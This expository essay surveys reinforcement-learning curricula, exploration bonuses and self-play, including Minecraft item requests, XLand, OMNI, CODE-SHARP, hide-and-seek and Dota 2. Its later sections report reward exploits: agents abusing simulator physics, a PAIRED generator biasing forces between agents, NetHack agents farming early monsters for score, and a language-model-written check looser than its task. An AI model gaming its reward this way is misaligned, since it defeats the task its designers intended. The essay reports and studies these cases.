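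The agent had no human play to learn from, but its controls were easier than a mouse and keyboard. It could craft an item with one action, and another action kept hitting a block for a set time. It also chose only about five actions per second, so with a discount factor of 0.999, a reward five minutes away kept 22 per cent of its value. Baker and colleagues' agent had the same discount factor but acted twenty times a second, so the same reward would have kept 0.25 per cent.

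The simplest scheme requests every item equally often. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain why this wastes effort, using an imagined chain of 100 tasks in which mastering each task makes only the next one learnable. At any moment, only one attempt in 100 is at a task the agent could start to learn, so the agent needs 100 times as much play to get the same practice as it would by attempting only that task.

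A curriculum should choose tasks that the agent can learn now. Many earlier methods choose tasks with a middling success rate, but this can fail when success depends partly on luck. If an agent can collect jungle planks only when it starts in a jungle, which happens 20 per cent of the time, its success rate stays at 20 per cent even after it has learned the task perfectly, and a method based on success rates would keep selecting that task indefinitely.

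Kanitscheider and colleagues measure learning progress instead, which is how much the success rate has recently changed. For each item, they keep a fast average of the agent's success, $p_{\text{fast}}$, and smooth it again to get a slower one, $p_{\text{slow}}$. While the agent is improving, the fast average runs ahead of the slow one. Once success levels off, at 20 per cent or any other value, the two averages meet. The curriculum uses the gap between them, after a correction $f$:

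$$\text{progress} = \left|f(p_{\text{fast}}) - f(p_{\text{slow}})\right|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1(1-2p)}$$

The correction gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent counts about eight times as much as a rise from 60 to 70 per cent. This suits the study's aim of learning as many items as possible rather than a few very reliably. The curriculum then draws about 90 per cent of its requests from the 20 per cent of items with the most progress.

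### Rewarding items nobody requested

An agent trained with a curriculum alone still has trouble with unfamiliar requests. An agent that can make stone tools but has never been asked for an iron axe hasn't learned what the code for that request means, and may act at random. If it happens to make an iron axe when the request is for something else, it gets no reward.

The exploration bonus addresses this by rewarding any item on the list, whatever the current request. The agent earns $0.5^N$ points for the $N$-th copy of an item in an episode, or half a point for the first and a quarter for the second, so the total for one item never exceeds 1 point. A copy counts only if it takes the agent above the most it has already held in that episode, so putting a log down and picking it up again earns nothing. Kanitscheider and colleagues multiply the bonus by a small coefficient before adding it to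 the main reward.

Researchers tried two versions of the exploration bonus. The fixed bonus applies to every item throughout training. The dynamic bonus drops an item once the agent obtains it in more than 10 per cent of requests, and restores it if the success rate falls back below that level.

| Training scheme | Items learned | What the agent could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal requests, no bonus | 17 | Some surface items, such as dirt, saplings and wooden tools |
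| Equal requests, fixed bonus | 43 | Almost all surface items, stone tools, a few iron items |
| Equal requests, dynamic bonus | About 70 | All surface and stone items, most iron and redstone items |
| One-way curriculum, dynamic bonus | 79, with repeated collapses | Almost as much as the two-way curriculum |
| Two-way curriculum, dynamic bonus | 82 | As with equal requests, plus half the gold items and a few diamond items |

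(Redstone is a mineral used in the game's simple machines. The one-way curriculum counts only improvements as progress, while the two-way curriculum also counts declines.)

The bonuses produced most of the improvement, raising the number of items from 17 to about 70, and the two-way curriculum added about 12 more. Kanitscheider and colleagues did not run the curriculum without a bonus, so its effect alone is unknown. The dynamic bonus also works like a curriculum because it changes which items earn extra reward as the agent learns.

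The fixed bonus performed worse because easy items distracted the agent. Its coefficient was 0.05, so the first copy of an item earned only 0.025 points. But 24 of the 107 items can be found or made on the surface, and collecting three copies of each would earn 1.05 points, slightly more than fulfilling one request. An agent that doesn't know how to fulfil a request may therefore earn more by gathering wood, dirt and seeds. The dynamic bonus stops rewarding these items as the agent learns them, so Kanitscheider and colleagues could raise the coefficient tenfold, to 0.5.

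The dynamic bonus also leaves the agent with skills that are no longer directly rewarded. Early in training, the agent earns a bonus for chopping a log. Once it can obtain logs reliably, a log earns nothing unless someone requests one. The agent still has to chop trees when the request is for an iron axe, so chopping becomes an instrumental skill. The agent retains this skill without a direct reward because later items depend on it.

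Designers could try the same with eating or building shelters, but this experiment did not, and none of its 107 items is food. The list includes shields, swords and armour, but the agent earned its reward only for obtaining them. Staying alive had some value, because death ended the episode and the agent could fulfil no further requests. Kanitscheider and colleagues measured the items the agent obtained, which gives little indication of how it stayed alive.

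### Forgetting and relearning

At its best, the agent trained with the one-way curriculum nearly matched the one trained with the two-way version, but it repeatedly lost the ability to collect a large share of items and then regained it. Kanitscheider and colleagues trace these cycles to groups of items that improve together. For example, an agent that already mines underground might get a little better at collecting saplings. The curriculum then assigns more saplings, so the agent spends more time on the surface and improves at collecting other surface items, which the curriculum then assigns too. Meanwhile, the agent gets worse at mining, but the one-way measure ignores declines, so the curriculum doesn't send the agent back underground.

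Only 24 items are on the surface, so the total drops sharply. After another 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, the curriculum detects some improvement underground and the agent recovers. The two-way curriculum avoids the collapse by assigning underground items as soon as success begins to fall, and this occasional practice is enough to preserve old skills.

The agent recovered quickly, and Kanitscheider and colleagues conclude that the network had retained much of the ability. Baker and colleagues' diamond-trained policy may also have kept some of the skills it no longer used. In Simon Says, however, the agent still received some requests for the neglected items, while the diamond reward gave no credit for hunting or shelter.

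Kanitscheider and colleagues describe the study as partial work that lacks the comparisons with other methods a full paper would need. Each result comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 GPUs. They report little variation between runs, and the differences between 17, 43 and 70 items are large enough to be convincing. The difference between 79 and 82 is too small to be convincing, although the learning curve clearly shows the cycles of forgetting. They also count an item as learned if the agent obtains it in more than 5 per cent of requests, so an agent that fails to make a diamond tool nine times out of ten still counts as having learned to make it.

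### Millions of tasks in XLand

Every request in Simon Says names an item, so most of what the agent learns is tied to the tech tree. In its XLand project, DeepMind tested whether a far greater variety of tasks would produce habits useful almost anywhere. XLand is a 3D environment in which a program generates the landscape and the rules of each game. The games often have several players, and their goals combine simple conditions, such as being near a certain object.

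DeepMind (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, made up of about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The training system adjusted its choice of tasks to keep them neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the accompanying paper, explains that DeepMind trained agents in successive generations, each of which began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. DeepMind measured progress by how scores were distributed across a separate set of tasks, so that a few very high scores could not mask many failures.

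The finished agents could play games they had never trained on, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Researchers noticed some general habits. An agent that didn't know how to reach its goal often moved objects around until it reached a rewarded state, then left things as they were. Agents also used objects to block another player's view, to retrieve other objects, and as ramps to higher ground.

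The agents received no reward for experimenting or building a ramp in themselves, so these look like instrumental skills. The variety of tasks probably made them worth learning. An agent with a single task can memorise a solution, but an agent with millions of tasks gains more from a habit that works fairly well in many of them.

However, the evidence for these habits is mostly observational, and some of it may be interpretation. An agent that pushes objects around will occasionally leave one against a ledge, and an observer who sees the agent climb up may call the object a ramp. DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether the agent intends these behaviours and that they often look accidental, but says that they occur consistently. That rules out a single lucky episode, but a general tendency to push things around would also produce ramps at a steady rate, without any deliberate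 ramp-building. A better test would compare how often the agent places an object against a ledge when its goal is above and when its goal is on the ground.

In one hand-made task, the agent had to build a ramp to reach an object across a chasm, but it fell in and couldn't get out. Its millions of training tasks had included no inescapable places, so avoiding them had never increased its return, and it hadn't learned to do so. The agent also failed when a task needed several ramps, and when it had to lead another player to a particular floor.

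### Measuring trial and error

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) provides firmer evidence that agents can learn to learn by trial and error. Its agent, AdA, gets several trials at each task. AdA and human players attempted the same 30 hand-made tasks, none of which had appeared in AdA's training. Both scored higher with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people did. On a larger set of tasks, more trials raised AdA's score in over 80 per cent of cases.

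These results are based on scores, not on an observer's interpretation of a video. If the agent had only been lucky, its tenth trial would on average have been no better than its first. But a rising score isn't enough to tell what the agent learned between trials, because the improvement could come from a useful experiment or from repeating whatever had worked.

Training gives such agents a reason to experiment. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) gives a similar agent's objective as the sum of reward over a series of episodes in the same environment. Suppose the agent has five episodes, and testing objects throughout the first raises its chance of success in each of the others from 20 to 60 per cent. Without discounting, it expects 2.4 successes, compared with 1 if it never experiments. Experimenting brings no reward by itself, but it raises the expected return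 as long as the return includes the later episodes.

Pappalardo's agent also sets its own goals. One policy searches for hard goals, and a second network predicts how often the main agent would still fail at each goal after some practice. The main agent then trains on goals of intermediate difficulty. A curriculum that measured only the first attempt would overestimate the difficulty of goals that the agent fails at first but can solve within a few attempts. In grid worlds with unfamiliar goals, rules and maps, this pretraining gave better results than starting from scratch or using the other curricula Pappalardo tried.

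### Language models that choose the tasks

A curriculum based on learning progress can spend a long time on trivial variations. An agent that has just learned to collect two logs will make progress on collecting three, then four. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to filter out such tasks. The model receives a list of what the agent can already do and predicts which other tasks a person would find interesting. The curriculum then divides the chance of choosing each "boring" task by 1,000.

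Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 repetitive ones such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones that served as distractions. They trained ten agents with each method for 100 million steps and counted a task as learned once its success rate reached 20 per cent.

| Method | Tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
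|---|---|---|
| Equal choice of tasks | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and language model (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

OMNI's agent also learned more of the repetitive tasks, about 68 against 46 with learning progress alone (the first column minus the second), although the curriculum almost never chose them. An agent that can make an iron pickaxe has already learned to gather several pieces of wood and stone, so it needs little separate practice at collecting a given number of them.

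The language model did almost as well as a perfect filter based on the researchers' own idea of what was interesting. But the researchers had created the boring tasks in this experiment by repeating the interesting ones, so the model had to recognise repetition, which is easier than judging what might prove useful in a new world. It also succeeded when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks or the same task under a different name.

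Zhang and colleagues removed enemies and the need for food from Crafter, and left out the sleeping and planting tasks because they no longer mattered much. This made the comparison of curricula cleaner but also removed the dangers that had led Hafner's agents to seal themselves in caves. The results therefore do not show whether a better curriculum encourages survival skills.

In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate tasks and write the code that checks for success. In their example, the agent could already find an apple, a knife and a potato. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. Its check for the slicing task required the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, then the potato to be sliced, but it didn't require the agent to use the knife. A reward written by a language model, like one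 written by a person, can be looser than the task description.

### Rewards that lead from one skill to the next

In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) gave a language model the game's source code and had it write a growing collection of small reward programs. Each program defines success at one skill and lists what the agent needs first. For example, the program for a stone pickaxe checks whether the agent has wood and stone and is near a crafting table. If stone is missing, it hands over to the program for mining stone, which may hand over to the program for making a wooden pickaxe. At every step, the agent sees the name of the skill it should use, and it earns a reward when it completes that skill.

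The system uses the language model a second time to check each proposal for errors, difficulty and novelty. It then trains a copy of the agent with the new skill included, and keeps the skill only if its success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points. Other parts of the system revise existing programs and give larger rewards for skills the agent often fails.

Bornemann and colleagues compared this system with OMNI and with ELLM, an earlier method in which a language model suggests goals from a description of the current situation. The agents trained for 100 million steps in Craftax-Classic without the game's own reward. The table shows their success rates across the game's 22 achievements.

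| Method | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| CODE-SHARP's skills with fixed sequences of steps | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| OMNI | 15.8% | 39.2% |
| ELLM | 8.1% | 39.8% |

The CODE-SHARP agent made iron swords and iron pickaxes in over 94 per cent of attempts and found diamonds in 16 per cent. Its lead looks larger by median than by mean because success rates tended to be either very high or very low, so a method that masters slightly more than half of the achievements gets a far higher median than one that masters slightly less than half. CODE-SHARP's mean score was about 1.7 times that of OMNI or ELLM. Dedieu and colleagues' agent obtained a comparable share of the maximum reward in only a million steps, but it trained on the game's own reward.

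The fixed-sequence version used the same trained agent and tests of success, but listed all the steps in advance instead of choosing the next one from the current situation. Its lower score suggests that much of CODE-SHARP's success depends on the programs that guide the agent. The policy can mine stone and make a pickaxe, but unlike the policies in DreamerV3 and the diamond-trained agent, it doesn't have to learn that one requires the other.

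The language model also had a considerable advantage. Bornemann and colleagues removed all mention of the 22 achievements from the material it received, but the source code still contains the rules of the game. When they restricted this information, performance depended heavily on what the language model had already learned in training.

### Does a skill still count as unrewarded?

If a language model writes a reward for placing torches and the agent learns to place them, the behaviour is a rewarded skill by the definition used here, even though no person asked for it, because a term of the reward directly reinforces it. Who wrote the code makes no difference to the agent. The skill may surprise the people running the experiment, but the surprise comes from the language model's choice of reward rather than from anything the agent worked out on its own.

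In a longer CODE-SHARP run on the full version of Craftax, the language model wrote one reward for walking to the edge of the lit area in the dark mines and another for placing a torch there. Each torch moves the edge outwards, so an agent that alternates between the two skills gradually explores the mine. Bornemann and colleagues report that the system used the torch skill as a prerequisite for others, which made the agent explore on its way to them. The reward programs therefore almost guaranteed exploration, although neither rewarded it directly.

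The agent that Baker and colleagues trained to obtain diamonds was rewarded for obtaining torches but rarely placed any. Rewarding torch placement at the edge of the light was much more effective, because each successful placement also set up the next one.

Unrewarded skills are harder to identify when a system has written dozens of rewards. The longer run produced about 90 skills, and someone who saw the agent eat or hide would have to check whether any of the programs rewarded that behavior. Even if none did, the run couldn't show whether agents learn to survive without being rewarded for it, because this agent couldn't die and had no need to protect itself. Bornemann and colleagues kept its health from falling below a minimum so that early deaths would not interrupt the search for new skills.

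### A task generator that helped one agent

Automatic curricula also create incentives for the task generator. Rewarding it for making an agent fail, for instance, encourages it to produce impossible tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposed PAIRED to avoid this. PAIRED trains a level generator alongside two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and the generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. Both agents score zero on an impossible level and full marks on a trivial one, so the generator gets no reward for either. It is rewarded only for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet.

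Regret-based curricula estimate regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, from the difference between the best known score and the agent's average score. Kanitscheider and colleagues point out a weakness of this method in games with a large element of chance. If the best known score came from a lucky episode, the average will stay below it even when the agent has nothing left to learn, and the curriculum will keep choosing that task.

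PAIRED failed in a different way when its designers applied it to a simulated robot. Dharna and colleagues recount that the generator changed the resistance of the robot's joints while the agent was moving, instead of designing a level in advance. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores, which increased the reward for both the generator and the antagonist but taught the protagonist very little.

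The researchers never fully established how the generator told the two agents apart. Once the agents had learned to move differently, the generator may have used the robot's position to identify which one was in control, and the antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that identified it. The generator has no such opportunity in a maze that stays fixed once the agents enter it, because both agents face the same walls.

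PAIRED also had trouble in more conventional settings. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) identify several shortcomings that limited PAIRED's performance despite its theoretical support. Their modified version matched or outperformed the best competing methods at training agents for unfamiliar mazes and racetracks.

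## Skills that come from competing with other agents

A curriculum needs a person or a program to choose the next task. In a competitive game, opponents that are also learning can take over this role. The designer writes one simple reward, such as a point for winning, and leaves it alone. As the opponents improve, behaviour that used to win stops winning, and the agent has to learn something new to earn the same reward. (XLand's multi-player tasks combined this effect with a curriculum.)

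Most of these experiments use self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Its opponents are always about as good as it is, so it wins roughly half of its games and any improvement earns it more reward. Milestone rewards stop once the agent has reached every milestone, but self-play keeps rewarding improvement because the copies soon catch up with the agent.

Opponents that learn can also change how useful a skill is. The earlier shelter calculation used a fixed chance of dying, which suits Minecraft because its zombies never get better at hunting. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that an agent hides from opponents who can learn. If it builds a fort straight away, it stays hidden in 90 per cent of games. If it first locks away a nearby ramp, it has less time to build and stays hidden in 85 per cent. Locking the ramp is therefore slightly harmful until the opponents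 learn to use it to climb into the fort. After that, the agent stays hidden in only 40 per cent of games if it leaves the ramp unlocked, but still in 85 per cent if it locks the ramp away. The skill has become very useful even though the reward is the same.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had agents play almost exactly this game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated area with walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place so that only their own team can unlock them.

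At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and no agent earns a reward. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes played by then |
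|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away, seekers follow | From early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area before building | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the fort and jump in | About 380 million |
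| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box they don't need before building | Later still |

Box surfing is possible because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, which works even when it isn't touching the ground. A seeker can drag a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, grab the box, and ride it across the floor to the fort.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted the forts but not the surfing, though neither skill was rewarded.

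The agents found other gaps in the physics, and Packt Hub lists several that OpenAI reported. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the play area by exploiting the way objects collide. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. Without the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it forever. Running away is an exploit because it defeats the purpose of the game. Surfing is harder to classify because the seekers still find the hiders, as the designers wanted.

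The evidence for the stages is better than the evidence for Hafner's sealed caves in Crafter. Baker and colleagues trained the agents three times from different random starts and tracked how far they moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Box movement during the preparation phase rises when forts appear, and ramp movement during the main phase rises when seekers start to climb. Box surfing shows up only as a slight increase in box movement, so the evidence for that stage comes more from watching the games.

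The hiders' reward would have been a poor measure of their skill, because it kept falling even after they learned to lock the spare boxes. It probably fell because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

The hiders also gave up no reward by building a shelter, because they can't earn any during the preparation phase, whereas the Minecraft agent in the shelter calculation gave up 200 steps of mining. At the discount factor of 0.998, a reward 96 steps away keeps 83 per cent of its value. Even under these conditions, forts took about 25 million episodes to appear, or 6 billion steps, which is 60 times the length of a DreamerV3 run.

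### What the stages depended on

In the standard set-up, each update of the network used a batch of 64,000 ten-step stretches of play. Agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, which took 34 hours. Larger batches reduced this time because the network needed fewer updates. Halving the batch to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents did not reach ramp defence within OpenAI's episode limit.

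Baker and colleagues do not explain this threshold. One possibility is that a small batch contains too few examples of a rare success, such as a seeker happening to use a ramp to get into a fort, for training to distinguish it from luck.

The results also depended on the critic, which could see the whole area during training, including everything hidden from the agents. When the researchers limited the critic to the agents' view, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps. A critic with full information can judge more accurately whether a fort will hold, so the hiders get credit sooner for building it. Minecraft agents normally learn without a critic that has full information.

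Variety in the game also affected how many stages appeared. With random walls and starting positions, even one hider and one seeker with seven boxes of fixed shape went through all six stages. Without walls, only four stages appeared with teams of varying size, and only two with one player on each side. In those one-on-one games, some hiders ran around holding a box as a shield. Walls may help because a hider can close off a corner or doorway with few boxes, so it is more likely to build a first crude fort by chance.

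### Novelty rewards and tests on new tasks

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same world with an exploration bonus instead of the hide-and-seek reward. The bonus was $0.1/\sqrt{N}$ for reaching a state that the agent had visited $N$ times. When a "state" meant only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved the boxes a lot. When it also included their rotation and speed, or everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, the agent moved them much less. With so many variables, almost every state is new, so the agent probably had little need to touch a box to earn the bonus. A different bonus, based on how badly a network predicted features of each state, did slightly better with full observations.

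"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" concludes that competition needs less guidance than rewarding novelty, because nobody has to specify which kinds of novelty are interesting. This is fair for the reward, but the designers also chose to include ramps, boxes and a locking action, so the world already contained the means for good strategies. The distance objects move is also a crude measure of how agents use them, since a hider can use a box by locking it where it stands.

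To test whether the skills were useful elsewhere, the researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks. They compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained with the exploration bonus.

| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Count boxes that have disappeared behind walls | Slightly worse than agents trained on novelty |
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
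| Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final result as training from scratch, but slower |

These agents had built shelters in millions of games, but this didn't help them build one around a cylinder. Agents from the first stage, before any shelters had appeared, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages.

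Baker and colleagues suggest that the network had mixed its skills together in a way that made them hard to reuse in further training. The researchers also reset the network's final layer before each task, which may have made reuse harder. In either case, an agent can learn a skill in one game and gain little from it in a closely related task.

### Capture the Flag

Hide-and-seek scores each side at every step, but many games have a clear result only at the end. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that adapt their own intermediate rewards for such a game.

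DeepMind's agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 steps, on a randomly generated map. An agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, a win at the end of the game is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a point at the start, so discounting alone might explain this failure.

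The game also awards points for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together and gave each its own random weights for these events. From time to time, the training program compared two agents' chances of winning. If one was much weaker, the program replaced its policy and weights with the other's, then sometimes changed the copied weights by 20 per cent in either direction. Each agent learned to maximise its own weighted score, while the copying favoured weights that led to wins.

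Agents with learned weights did better in a test without opponents, where pairs of agents fetched flags. They brought back 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for otherwise identical agents that used the game's standard points. The full agent, which also had a two-speed memory, brought back 37. A version trained only on fetching brought back 44, so training against opponents had taught most of what this simpler task needed.

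The researchers then looked for habits without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They cut recorded games into two-second clips and described each moment by 56 yes-or-no features, such as which room the agent was in and whether it could see its teammate. A neural network compressed each clip into a short list of numbers, and a statistical method sorted the clips into 32 groups. The researchers could then watch the clips in each group, name the behaviour, and count how often an agent showed it.

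Some agents waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a tactic known as camping. Camping appeared early in training, and only in agents with the two-speed memory. Following a teammate who carried the flag became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base was most common towards the end.

None of the 13 events is waiting, following or standing guard, so these skills are strictly unrewarded. But they can lead to events that do earn points. For example, an agent that camps is well placed to pick up the flag. Home defence became more common as the learned penalty for letting opponents capture a flag roughly doubled, so the agent's own reward increasingly favoured defence.

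The method can find only habits that its 56 features describe, and people name the habits it finds. But it provides the counts that the Minecraft item experiment lacked. With features such as "it is dark" and "there are blocks on every side", researchers could use it to measure how often an agent takes shelter.

### Dota 2 and creep blocking

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a central building in each other's base. A match takes about 20,000 steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent trained by self-play that beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

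OpenAI Five's reward was heavily shaped. Each hero earned 5 points when the team won and lost 1 point for dying. It also earned 0.006 points per unit of gold, along with rewards for experience, health and magical energy. About 830 units of gold were therefore worth as much as winning the match. Berner and colleagues based the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its theoretical guarantees do not apply. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6 because the gold and experience from a kill were already worth so much. Whether the reward favours a behaviour therefore depends on all of its terms together.

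The designers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI (2018) explains that this prevents the agents from finding situations in which both sides gain. Without it, two teams could both score well by leaving each other alone and gathering gold. Making two agents compete therefore requires giving them conflicting rewards, not just putting them in the same world.

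In a simpler one-on-one version of the game, OpenAI compared its shaped reward with a reward given only for winning. The win-only agent learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while, but it still reached the level of semi-professional players. The best agent trained with the shaped reward was stronger. Unlike in Capture the Flag, the final result was enough to learn from. An agent in a one-on-one match can't lose because of a teammate's mistakes, so the result is a clearer signal of how well it played.

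One OpenAI agent also learned a skill called creep blocking with a special reward for it, while another learned it without one. Creeps are small units that march in groups towards the enemy base without a player controlling them. A hero can slow its own creeps by walking in front of them, so that the two sides meet closer to its own buildings, where it is safer to collect gold. OpenAI had used the special reward to teach this to its one-on-one agent. A team member later left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, to see how much a longer run would help. When he returned, the agent had learned to block creeps without any reward or guidance for it.

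Creep blocking is a clear instrumental skill because it helps a hero gain gold and experience and reduces how much an opponent gains. The story shows that the special reward was unnecessary, at least when training ran long enough. But it concerns only one agent, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often the agent blocked creeps or when it began.

Competition did not make the agents cautious in general. Human players tend to hold back when their hero is badly hurt, but Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five seemed very precise in judging when an attack by such a hero was worth the risk. A dead hero in Dota 2 returns after a delay, so death is a limited setback, and the agent apparently accepted that risk.

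### Worlds where the aim is to survive

In other experiments, competitors make it harder to survive. *Neural MMO* (2019) presents a world modelled on massively multiplayer online games, in which many agents forage and fight on random maps. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports that standard reinforcement learning with simple networks produced exploration and specialisation in this world.

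An agent rewarded for staying alive is rewarded almost directly for foraging, but less directly for exploring or specialising. On its own, it could live off the nearest patch of food. Once competitors strip that patch, it has a reason to travel or to live off something the others neglect. Later work made some of these behaviours into goals. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) includes exploring and acquiring skills among its tasks.

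*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) used evolution instead of training each agent on a reward. Its simulations hold more than 60,000 agents at once, each with its own neural network. A network spreads through the population when the agents that carry it survive and reproduce. The agents evolved to fetch resources over long distances, find food by sight, and prey on one another.

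Some of these behaviours appeared only when both the world and the population were large enough, and they were more stable and consistent at larger scales. Size could matter because a long journey for resources can only be worthwhile in a large world, and because a larger population tries more random variations, so a useful one is more likely to turn up. A predator also needs enough prey to live on. Bejjani and colleagues also found that the agents' senses affected which behaviours emerged.

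### Cycles and blind spots

In self-play, an agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock loses to a copy that has switched to paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock again. OpenAI guarded against what it calls "strategy collapse" by having its Dota agent play 20 per cent of its games against older versions of itself. An agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy then loses some of those games, and training on the losses can restore the skill.

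Agents may drop a skill because they have found a better one, rather than because they are cycling through the same strategies. The agents that followed flag carriers may have stopped for this reason. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind on a similar case, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by self-play. Over 40 days, it discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then abandoned some for sequences of its own, which professionals now study.

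Agents can also become too specialised in beating opponents like themselves. OpenAI's first Dota agent, in March 2017, beat the game's scripted players but struggled against people. It began to beat people after the researchers randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and other properties during training. When one test player later kept beating the one-on-one agent, the researchers fixed this by adding more variation.

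The stronger agents still had weaknesses. When OpenAI opened its final Dota agent to the public, it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it. In Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses on a single fixed map. After six hours, the testers could win consistently by learning which routes the agents used most and avoiding them. On new random maps, the testers won only 25 per cent of games.

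### The large fort that never appeared

Competition produces a skill only if that skill is the easiest way to win. Baker and colleagues tested this by adding food to hide-and-seek. Hiders earned extra points for eating, but only while all of them were out of sight. They learned to build their forts around the food.

The researchers then made each piece of food disappear when a hider ate it and reappear elsewhere in a central square, so that only a fort around the whole square would protect every piece. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the play area, hiders learned to build such a fort after 15 billion steps of experience. They needed 45 billion steps when the sides were a fifth as long, and when the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

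In another version, the seekers earned points for collecting food and the hiders lost the same amount. After about 70 billion steps, the hiders had learned to push the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and to wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected a very large fort over as much of the food as possible, but the hiders never built one. Walling in the seekers protected the food just as well and took far fewer boxes.

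A similar problem arises when an agent gives up too early on a skill that would help. Berner and colleagues gradually gave their Dota agent control over more of the game's actions. The agent sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action, presumably because its first clumsy attempts did more harm than good. It then stopped encountering the few situations where the action would have helped, no matter how much its opponents improved.

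## When the unintended skill is an exploit

The hiders protected their food by walling in the seekers, a shortcut that still suited the game. Other agents earned reward through shortcuts that defeated the reward's purpose. Many of these exploits came from rewards that looked reasonable, such as the game's own score, and some took considerable skill.

### Killing monsters near the entrance

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game played with typed commands. To win, a player must descend about 50 randomly generated levels, fetch an amulet and carry it back to the surface. A win can take hundreds of thousands of steps, so an agent that earned points only for winning would almost never earn any. Instead, designers usually train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a new level.

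Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge competition learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there repeatedly. Their scores rose while they got no closer to the amulet.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022), the organisers' report, explains that entries were ranked by number of wins and then by median score. No agent won the game, so the median decided the ranking. Each agent had to play a variety of starting characters, including weak ones such as tourists and healers. Better results with the strongest characters hardly move a median, so teams worked on their weak characters, and some kept their agents on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

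The three best entries were hand-written programs. The best entry in the neural category appears to have stayed on the first level, but it used a network only for fighting, and its programmers wrote the exploration routine by hand. In at least some cases, people found the exploit and built it into the agent. The competition is therefore weaker evidence about what training produces than it is usually taken to be, though it shows what the score encouraged.

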